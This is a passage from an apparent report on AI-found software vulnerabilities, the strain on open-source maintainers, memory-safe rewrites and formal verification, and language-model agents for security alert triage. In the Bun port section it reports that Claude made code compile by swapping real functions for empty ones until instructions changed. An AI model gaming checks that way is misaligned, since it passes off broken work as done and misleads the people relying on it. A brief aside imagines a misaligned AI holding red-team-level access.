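| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspicion that Claude produced, so the top row is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities exist. About 28,000 of the November candidates had gone neither through outside review nor directly to a maintainer.

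Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without outside review. In October Anthropic had put the number of these unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the count fell because many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings. Some maintainers had presumably received more than one report of the same flaw and had to identify the duplicates themselves.

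### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. A finding counted as correct even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

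Claude is less reliable at rating the severity of flaws than at finding real ones. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical. In September, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

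The difference between a bug and a vulnerability accounts for much of what happened at curl. In October 2026 Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the findings to maintainers without human review. The curl project signed up. On 5 November it received an email with 45 reported vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts on the 45:

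| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

About 91% of the scanner's reports identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities. He also noted that curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. One report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

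An early version of the scanner had done much better in a previous test. Penetration testers checked 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. The curl results don't contradict this, because the earlier test covered only findings rated high or critical, and curl received none rated high. Curl is also among the most closely examined programs in the world, so any remaining bugs are likely to be minor.

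Other findings have been serious. Anthropic describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, that would have let an attacker forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

### Twenty-five reports a day

The security company Tuskira studied the first nine weeks of Anthropic's vulnerability reports, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Anthropic reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in that time, or about 25 a day, and there were 97 known patches, or about 1.5 a day. Maintainers therefore received 16.5 reports for every known patch, and the backlog grew by about 24 vulnerabilities a day.

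This makes maintainers look slower than they may have been. If they had repaired every flaw exactly 59 days after hearing about it, and reports had arrived at 25 a day, only flaws reported in the first four days would have had patches at the end of the nine weeks. That is 100 of 1,575, or 6%, the same as the actual share. A share this low, so early, could mean either that repairs take about two months or that most of the flaws will never be fixed.

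The November figures are more informative because the reports had had longer to produce patches.

| | Nine weeks to 22 May | 22 May to 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 63 | 164 |
| New reports | 1,596 | 3,491 |
| New known patches | 97 | 532 |
| Reports a day | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| Patches a day | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Reports per patch | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Unpatched at the end | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patch rate doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. At 3.2 patches a day, the 4,458 remaining reports would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic sent no more.

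By November, all the reports from before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 61% of the reports would still have had no known patch. The true share could be lower if many of those reports were among the duplicates Anthropic later removed. Still, slow repair now looks like a real problem rather than just a result of counting too soon.

Anthropic has said that it probably misses some patches, because maintainers may fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and the company then has to use Claude to look for the change. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it also conceded that the low number of patches reflects a real problem and that Mythos Preview was adding work to an overloaded system.

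VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since September. It counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the dashboard and withholds most details until a disclosure deadline passes. The dashboard total rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, and VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE numbers for flaws credited to Anthropic. Both suggest that 217 is too low. VulnCheck fairly complains that Anthropic's published records do not agree with each other.

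### The maintainers' side

OpenSSL, whose encryption library protects a large share of internet traffic, used to get around nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting about 70, its team told Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Stenberg says in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that a report takes hours to days to assess. If each one takes four hours, the monthly workload has grown from 36 hours to about 280, which is nearly two people's full-time work, not including the time to write patches.

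Better reports have not solved this. Early AI-generated reports were often entirely made up. Stenberg shows one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. A maintainer who knows the code can dismiss such a report fairly quickly, but a technically correct report takes longer because somebody has to decide whether an attacker could use the flaw. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that the reports he saw 18 months earlier were "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports with a working exploit because an engineer can verify them at once.

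Many reports are also duplicates. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

By Stenberg's account, he filed the 45 curl reports over several days to spare his colleagues. By 18 November, 13 days after the email arrived, his experienced team had assessed all 45 and dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. In a few cases the scanner's suggested patch was almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Users had never run into most of the bugs, and Stenberg may withdraw curl from the service if the findings stay this trivial.

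That effort came at the end of a hard year for curl's maintainers. They had stopped accepting security reports in July to recover from months of heavy work, and started again on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Anyone who found a serious flaw in July would have had to wait to report it or reach the team some other way.

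### From a patch to a protected machine

A maintainer's patch protects a machine only after it is installed there. FreeBSD published its patch and advisory within a week of Carlini's report, but most flaws take much longer to patch.

When maintainers reply to a bug report, they usually do so quickly. Tuskira found a median of about five hours between a report and its acknowledgement. Such medians leave out unanswered reports, and by November more than a quarter of Anthropic's reports had received no reply.

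After somebody writes the patch, it has to get into a version that people can install. Developers normally make a change in the *main branch*, the version they are working on, and then copy it into the older versions that most users run. Sometimes they forget. Roi Nisimi, discussing his research in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), calls the result a "backport gap". The repair is public, but the released version is still vulnerable. Searching for such gaps used to be very hard and is now easy, for attackers as well as defenders.

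Other projects then have to adopt the new version. Tuskira found that one flaw in the image software ImageMagick can affect 18 or more packages built from it.

Many companies start work only when an advisory appears in a public database, but about 95% of the vulnerabilities in Tuskira's study had no public advisory yet. The main catalogue is also growing faster than forecast. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) notes that in mid-2026 an association of incident response teams forecast about 66,000 new CVEs for the whole year. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that the total had passed 67,000 by mid-September. VulnCheck counted 93,450 by 9 November. About 0.5% of these were credited to Anthropic, so its programme accounts for a small part of what security teams have to read.

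Companies then test the patch, because a stricter input check can reject data that the old version accepted, and one upgrade may require several others. Tuskira estimates that this step takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages and longer for embedded or regulated systems. It estimates three to five months from the private report to an installed fix, based on adding up typical delays rather than tracking individual flaws through the whole process.

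Estimates of how long repairs take vary widely depending on what is counted. GitLab cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which gives a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers are known to be using, up from 32 days. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of such flaws. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a study that found a half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party components, meaning half remained after almost a year. If a constant share of the remaining flaws were repaired each day, about 84% would be left after 90 days.

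Repairs are delayed partly because each company repeats the same work. IBM and Red Hat considered a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component used by 285,000 business applications. They estimated that repairing each application separately would take 5.7 million hours, or 20 hours per application, and cost $712.5 million. Both companies sell help with this problem, so the estimate is best read as an illustration.

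Administrators can save time by finding out which machines are exposed. In an example from Tuskira, a company has 1,200 servers running nginx when a critical flaw appears. Only some have the faulty module, and fewer use it in a vulnerable way. After ruling out the servers that outsiders cannot reach or that other defences protect, the company has three to patch urgently.

### How fast attackers use disclosed flaws

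Attackers can now write exploits for disclosed flaws very quickly. According to the analysis for the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Anthropic was testing its own model, and most attackers did not have access to it. But for the FreeBSD flaw, public exploit code was available within six days of the advisory.

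There is less evidence that attackers are making much use of this ability. Of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck found only two on its list of those that attackers have exploited. One was a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let outsiders read its database. The number will probably rise, because the list includes only vulnerabilities that someone noticed being exploited, and many of the 442 had been public for just a few months.

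Exploit code has long been much more common than known attacks. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025, but added only 884 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones that year. Criminals need a reason to attack a particular program, and they often have easier options. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in October 2026 that attackers were still getting into critical infrastructure with tools they already knew how to use.

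The main danger is to widely used software that attackers can reach over the internet, where a few days' delay in patching can matter a great deal. The speed of exploit writing alone does not show that every published patch leads to a wave of attacks.

### When publishing a patch helps attackers first

Attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Suppose 1,000 servers run a faulty program, and administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers every 43 days. An attacker who needs 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit will find about 617 servers still vulnerable, while one who needs a single day will find about 984.

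If the maintainers say nothing, all 1,000 servers stay vulnerable, but only to attackers who discover the flaw themselves. Publishing therefore helps attackers first when few of them already knew about the flaw, the patch is easy to turn into an exploit, and installation is slow. It helps defenders immediately when attackers are already using the flaw, as is common with ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays). By VulnCheck's count, 56.4% of the vulnerabilities newly linked to ransomware in 2025 were first exploited as zero-days.

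AI changes both sides of this comparison. It shortens the time an attacker needs after publication, so there is reason to have the update ready on every supported version before the details come out. It also makes a secret flaw less likely to stay secret. VulnCheck argues that while Anthropic's findings wait for review, other people with AI tools, including attackers, will discover many of the same flaws. Some evidence supports this. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Torvalds's complaint about duplicates shows that researchers with similar tools tend to find similar flaws.

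Open-source projects often keep a flaw under embargo, telling only a few trusted people while they prepare the release. In an article summarised by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can work out an exploit from clues that are already public, which makes embargoes less useful. He wants projects to patch and release faster. A backport gap is the worst version of this problem, because attackers can read the fix before users have anything to install.

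The curl project has largely stopped keeping minor flaws secret. Stenberg posted the 45 reports as public issues before the team had assessed them, so that anyone could comment or offer a fix. This is sensible for flaws that are hard to exploit and do little damage, since extra help is worth more than secrecy, but only if the severity rating is right. The scanner had rated none of the 45 above medium, and the maintainers agreed, but a serious flaw mislabelled as minor would have been public with no patch available.

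### Fewer reports, or better ones

Some projects have tried to discourage weak reports by changing the incentives. curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 because so many were worthless. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes other methods. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, now checks researchers' identities and lets customers limit how many reports they receive. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, makes researchers destroy one unit of the currency Solana for each report they want considered for a reward. They lose it even if the report is a genuine duplicate, so the rule also deters honest researchers who worry that someone else reported the bug first.

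These measures do little when a company reports thousands of real bugs without asking for money. In that case, filtering the findings before they reach maintainers is more useful. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) describes a pilot by Microsoft and GitHub on six open-source projects. Centrum.cz reports that an AI system produced 9,791 findings. Automatic sorting and human experts reduced these to 99 reports, each with a proposed fix, and maintainers had resolved 55 by 15 November.

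That is 56%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The comparison favors the pilot, which covered only six projects and could choose what to send. Still, a maintainer would clearly prefer 99 checked reports to 9,791 unchecked ones. But human checking limits how many flaws can be reported, which is why Anthropic started OSS Scanner. Anthropic says the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline, but a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding and notifies the maintainers.

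### Pooling the work

Companies and governments have also set up shared bodies to handle reports. Infosecurity Magazine counts five private ones announced between May and July 2026. Three of them show how differently such bodies can work:

- **Akrites**, run by the Linux Foundation, is meant to serve the people who maintain the original projects. It plans a shared team to respond to vulnerabilities and a standard process for disclosing them. Anthropic and OpenAI are partners.
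- **Athena**, led by the software company Chainguard, collects flaws that its members find, patches them privately and gives members repaired versions before the flaws become public. Chainguard said in July that it had already processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities.
- **Lightwell**, from IBM and Red Hat, writes patches for the exact old versions that paying customers still run. The companies say they have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers.

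Akrites comes closest to what an overworked volunteer needs. Lightwell could shorten the slow steps after a patch exists, because its customers would not have to upgrade. Athena's early repairs protect its members, but everyone else stays vulnerable for longer than if the patch were published immediately. Early release also creates a risk, because anyone who obtains a repaired version can compare it with the public one and see what changed. A store of 40,000 flaws, many perhaps still unpatched elsewhere, would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

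In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability findings from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix anything, and that at launch the White House had not said which agency would run it day to day or how the data would be protected. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool that looks for duplicates and helps with validation.

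Removing duplicates would help with the problem Torvalds described, if researchers report to Gold Eagle before they write to the maintainers. But the programme does not supply people to write patches. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

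In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers cope with bug reports. Divided equally among the 680 projects that Anthropic had contacted by November, the grants would come to about $18,000 each, enough for at most a few months of one engineer's time.

With so few people to make repairs, some flaws have to wait. Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, and that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". He advised agencies to concentrate on systems connected to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That is sound advice for this year's backlog, but in the same talk he said his team had used an advanced AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw that could only crash a program into a way to run code on the machine remotely. Flaws that were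 once safe to ignore may therefore need to be reassessed when a new model comes out.

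## Rewriting and proving software to remove whole classes of flaws

Maintainers would have fewer reports to work through if their programs could not contain certain kinds of flaw. A *memory-safe language* prevents errors such as buffer overflows by rejecting faulty code during compilation or by stopping the program before it does damage. *Formal verification* goes further by using a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. Rewriting software in a memory-safe language and formally verifying it both used to cost too much for most existing programs, but language models have made rewriting far cheaper.

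### A password check and a length check

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives a short example in C. A program copies the user's password into an 8-byte buffer without checking its length. It then compares the password with the correct one and sets a variable called `success` if they match. A long input can overflow the buffer and overwrite `success`, so the program prints "Welcome!" even if the password is wrong.

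Google's Gemini model translated this code into Rust, a memory-safe language. The Rust version keeps the input in a string that grows to fit, so a long password cannot overwrite another variable. When a Rust program uses a fixed buffer, it checks the length as it runs. If the FreeBSD routine had been written in ordinary Rust, it would have stopped when given a 97-byte credential. An attacker might still have crashed the server but could not have taken it over this way.

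Rust catches other errors before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that uses memory after its owner has released it. This rules out use-after-free errors, which sanitizers can detect only when a test triggers them.

A proof about the FreeBSD routine could start from the specification "never write past byte 128". The patched code meets it because the header takes 32 bytes and the credential at most 96. The original code could write as far as byte 432, so an attempted proof would have failed and exposed the flaw. Symbolic execution can also settle a case this simple, but a proof has to cover loops of any length as well. This is usually done by finding a condition that is true before the first pass through the loop and that every pass keeps true.

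### What happened at Android

Google has favoured memory-safe languages for new Android code since 2019. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that between 2019 and 2024, memory errors fell from 223 to fewer than 50, and their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

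If the percentages and counts cover the same flaws, other kinds of vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to perhaps 150 over those years. More code or more searching could explain the rise, but the new languages evidently did not eliminate those flaws.

Google left most of Android's old C and C++ in place, and flaws in that code became rarer as people found and fixed them, so Rust does not account for the whole decline in memory flaws. The density of flaws is better evidence of Rust's effect. Google has found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. People have had much longer to search the older code, but even if they have found only one in ten of the Rust flaws, the density in Rust would still be about 500 times lower.

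That one flaw was in *unsafe* code. Rust lets programmers mark a block as unsafe and do things the compiler cannot check, such as calling a C library. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If that code were as flawed as C, it would contain about 200 memory flaws. Google found only that one, a buffer overflow in an image library, and fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made it harmless anyway by turning the overflow into a crash.

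Rust also seems to save Google's developers work. Code changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the developers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although teams may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it.

### HACMS and seL4

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tried formal verification on vehicles and hired a red team to attack them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles and all their source code and documents, and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. The team could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves.

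Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language they had designed to generate memory-safe C. They proved that the new software was memory safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team, again given the full source code, spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed.

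Few real systems consist entirely of verified code, so the researchers next added ordinary Linux and a camera program. They kept these in a separate partition using seL4, a verified *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges). The researchers then gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. A misaligned AI might start with roughly the same access. The red team destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not get out of the partition or interfere with the flight. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, withstood the same kind of test.

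At DEF CON, hackers also failed to break into the HACMS quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that a red team had hijacked a conventional version through its camera by overwriting the keys that protected its radio link. The conventional version, unlike the HACMS one, had no barrier between the camera and the rest of the system.

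Surviving a few weeks of attack would be modest evidence by itself, since a better team might have succeeded. The proofs make it much stronger evidence, because the attackers were in effect testing whether the proofs' assumptions held in a real vehicle. But the attackers could not touch the hardware, which the researchers assumed was correct. Radio jamming could also still have blocked messages.

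The proofs took a lot of work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct, and nine more on research and tools. The largest project in the AI Cyber Challenge final has 4.9 million lines, and at eleven person-years per 10,000 lines, proving it correct would take about 5,400 person-years. Fisher and her colleagues therefore recommend verifying small pieces of software that much else depends on, such as kernels and compilers. They also advise writing the code and its proof together, because existing code is harder to verify.

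Language models could reduce the human effort this takes by writing the proofs. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so nobody would need to trust the model or read 480,000 lines of proof, though somebody would still have to read the specification. Model-written patches lack this advantage because they can pass every test and still be wrong.

### Translating C automatically

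Older tools can already translate C into Rust, but they put the translated code in unsafe blocks, which keeps the original memory errors. DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to produce safe code instead, and cited language models as one reason to try. The program aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). Six teams began work in June 2025. One of them, from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

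Intel's tool for the programme, IDEAS, gives the model very little freedom. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, explain how it works:

1. Ordinary software picks the next function or data structure, starting with those that others depend on, and collects the code the model needs to see.
2. The model translates that one piece. The compiler rejects the result if it contains any unsafe code, and the model tries again.
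3. The model writes a thin wrapper so that the remaining C can call the new Rust. The wrapper may contain unsafe code because it is only temporary.
4. If tests exist, IDEAS runs them on the mixture of C and Rust. A failure sends the piece back for a new translation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 of 80 C projects well enough to pass every test, and GPT-5.4 translated 70. The projects came from TRACTOR's evaluators, and each was chosen to exercise risky uses of memory. Without feedback from the tests, the totals fell to 73 and 63, respectively. The projects had at most 3,000 lines each, and some had only a single test.

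A larger trial had worse results. Arvinte and Cornelius translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, software for tracking changes to files, and withheld its tests. The translation compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. In one place, it compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, which is memory safe but always gave the wrong answer. A developer working with an AI agent needed eight hours and $6.50 in model costs to get one important command and a benchmark running.

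Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, thinks showing that a translation behaves like the original is harder than producing the translation. Old projects often have poor tests, and the code may be the only record of what the program should do. Models can also help with testing. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the C libraries, covering 88% of the code's branches on average, at a cost of about $13 per library. Such tests can confirm that the two versions agree, but not that the original was correct.

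### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used an unreleased Claude model to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that porting Bun's 535,496 lines took 11 days, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

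Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating common patterns and a list of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. One copy of the model wrote the code, two others looked for errors without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. For a time, Claude got code to compile by replacing functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions.

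Bun already had more than a million automatic checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig, and the port had to pass them all. Few old C projects have comparable tests.

| | Rewriting by hand | libgit2 | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1 billion | 112,000 | 535,496 |
| Cost | $1 trillion | About $2,500 | About $165,000 |
| Cost per line | $1,000 | 2 cents | 31 cents |
| Result | An industry estimate that Wallach cites | Compiled, but several commands failed | Passed its tests |

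The AI figures cover only the models and leave out people's time, so the true gap is smaller. It is probably still very large.

Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, reports that the port handled memory leaks and connection failures that had affected the old version. Bun has since released the port as version 1.4. Most of this evidence concerns reliability rather than how well the port resists attack.

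### Unsafe code and new mistakes

Much of the new Bun is still outside the compiler's protection. An AI-generated audit that Bun (2026) published a week after the merge counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could be removed. In July the code still had about 13,000. Bun also relies on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine, which the port did not replace.

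Unsafe code can also cause memory errors in the safe code that calls it. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* summarises a bug report about a function that could return a reference to memory the program had already released. The compiler gave no warning because the function's callers were ordinary safe code. Bun's audit likewise found functions that were marked safe but were not.

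Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a line both checked a value and updated a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left the equivalent line out of released versions, so the list went out of date. In another, a wrong constant lowered the number of file names Bun could store and exposed an old off-by-one error that the port had copied. Rust stopped the program, whereas the old version on macOS and Linux could have written past the end of an array.

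Reviewing the port was a bigger problem than writing it. The port added just over a million lines, which would take a person about 5,000 hours to check at 200 lines an hour. Sumner read many files himself and otherwise checked that the reviewing models were catching errors. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis made largely by AI agents, found no formal approval from a human reviewer. It also reports that a security review after the merge fixed 36 problems that could be reached in practice. Developers discarded three automatic repairs from that review, including one that introduced a use-after-free.

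### What a safe language or a proof leaves out

Translating Wallach's password program from C to Rust left the correct password in the code, where anyone who examines the program can find it. The AI Cyber Challenge also included flaws in Java, which is a memory-safe language. Rust would not have stopped Jia Tan either, because he had permission to change the code. Even a safe stop can do harm, as when a Rust program at the internet company Cloudflare halted on a missing value in November 2025 and caused an outage.

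A proof shows only that software meets its specification. A version of the FreeBSD routine that rejected every message would be useless, but it would satisfy the specification because it would never write past byte 128. Security also depends on configuration. seL4 separates partitions except where the designer allows them to communicate, so a careless designer could allow the camera program to send commands to the motors.

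Errors can also lie just outside the proved part of a system. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, but these were in an unverified component and in CompCert's description of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, they found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested, and CompCert's middle stages are verified. Attacks such as Spectre, which extract secrets by exploiting the way a processor guesses what to do next, violate assumptions about hardware that most proofs and all memory-safe languages rely on.

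Nobody has the resources to review everything at once, so the order of work matters. Wallach would start with *parsers*, the code that turns incoming bytes into data a program can use, because attackers control what parsers read. Google has already replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Parsers are also small enough that a person can read the rewritten code, and developers can run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the results.

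## Language models in intrusion detection and response, 2023–2026

An intruder with a stolen password can log in even when the code is secure, so someone has to notice the intrusion. In a large organisation, this is the job of the *security operations centre* (SOC), a team of analysts who watch its computers and respond to alerts. Logs from many machines go into one searchable store, called a SIEM (security information and event management system), which raises an alert whenever records match a rule.

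Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues write in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that hardly any turn out to be break-ins. Often the detection rule has worked correctly but the activity is innocent, as when an administrator runs a command that intruders also use. A first-line analyst therefore has to *triage* each alert, which means checking the surrounding records and either closing the alert or *escalating* it to a more experienced colleague. Escalating a harmless alert wastes the colleague's time, while closing a real one can let the attack continue because nobody may look at it again.

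### Following one alert

Early assistants mostly answered analysts' questions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent GPT-4 3,090 queries. The most common reason was to understand a command (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). The analysts made the important decisions themselves.

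Newer systems search the logs on their own. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes several models that work together to query logs and add context early in an investigation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) presents an agent that looks up how important the affected machine is, compares the alert with known threats, and then closes or escalates the alert and gives its reasons. The agent beat a set of fixed rules in a test of only six alerts, and the difference in detection came from one of them.

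AIDA, which Tsegai and colleagues designed, divides the work among four agents. Suppose a company's web server returns errors to dozens of requests from one address, and a rule raises an alert. AIDA might handle it like this:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests everything else that the address did in the same hour.
2. The Executor runs the search and adds the result to a ledger in which no agent can change earlier entries. The address has asked for hundreds of pages that do not exist.
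3. The Strategist forms a hypothesis, that somebody is guessing page names to find hidden parts of the site. It commits to a verdict of "attack" and cites the records.
4. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for weaknesses. It objects that the company's own link checker would leave the same traces.
5. The Judge can decide the case or send it back. Here it requests evidence that would rule out the link checker. A second search shows the same address trying passwords on the login page, and the Judge escalates the alert.

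The Judge would have needed positive evidence of a harmless cause, or a thorough enough investigation, to close the alert. AIDA stops at the verdict, but in a SOC that lets software respond, the next step is containment, such as blocking the address, disconnecting the server or suspending an account. An agent can propose containment to an analyst or carry it out on its own.

### Why models dismissed real attacks

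Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA with five simpler ways of organising a model's work. They replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack and gave each system 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. All the systems used GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025, and could search the same logs.

The simpler methods missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The most basic of them, which made up to three searches and then gave a verdict, performed best. Two methods reviewed their own verdicts and did worse after the review. One corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 correct verdicts wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

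Many mistakes followed searches that found nothing. A method that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, but the methods tended to treat it as evidence that the alert was a false alarm.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225). Its designers wrote its rules after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on others. This attack was also easy to separate from normal activity. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, compared with the 96.9% that AIDA caught. Nobody could have known to write that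 filter beforehand, but its success makes the test weak evidence of how AIDA would handle attacks that resemble ordinary work.

The alerts that the simpler methods missed may also matter less than the percentages suggest, because all 225 alerts came from one campaign. Even the worst method escalated 67 of them, and a single alert might have been enough for an analyst to uncover the rest. But only two alerts came from the stage at which the attacker gained extra privileges, so an intruder who skips the noisy scanning might trigger no more than two.

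### Other tests of investigation

Scores on other tests range from nearly perfect to nearly zero, probably in part because the tests give models different amounts of help. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) supplied the network recording behind each alert. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, asked models questions about two staged incidents and let them search the logs. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, gave models one alert and asked for a fact several steps away from it. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave models raw Windows logs and no hint about what to look for.

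| Test | What the model receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
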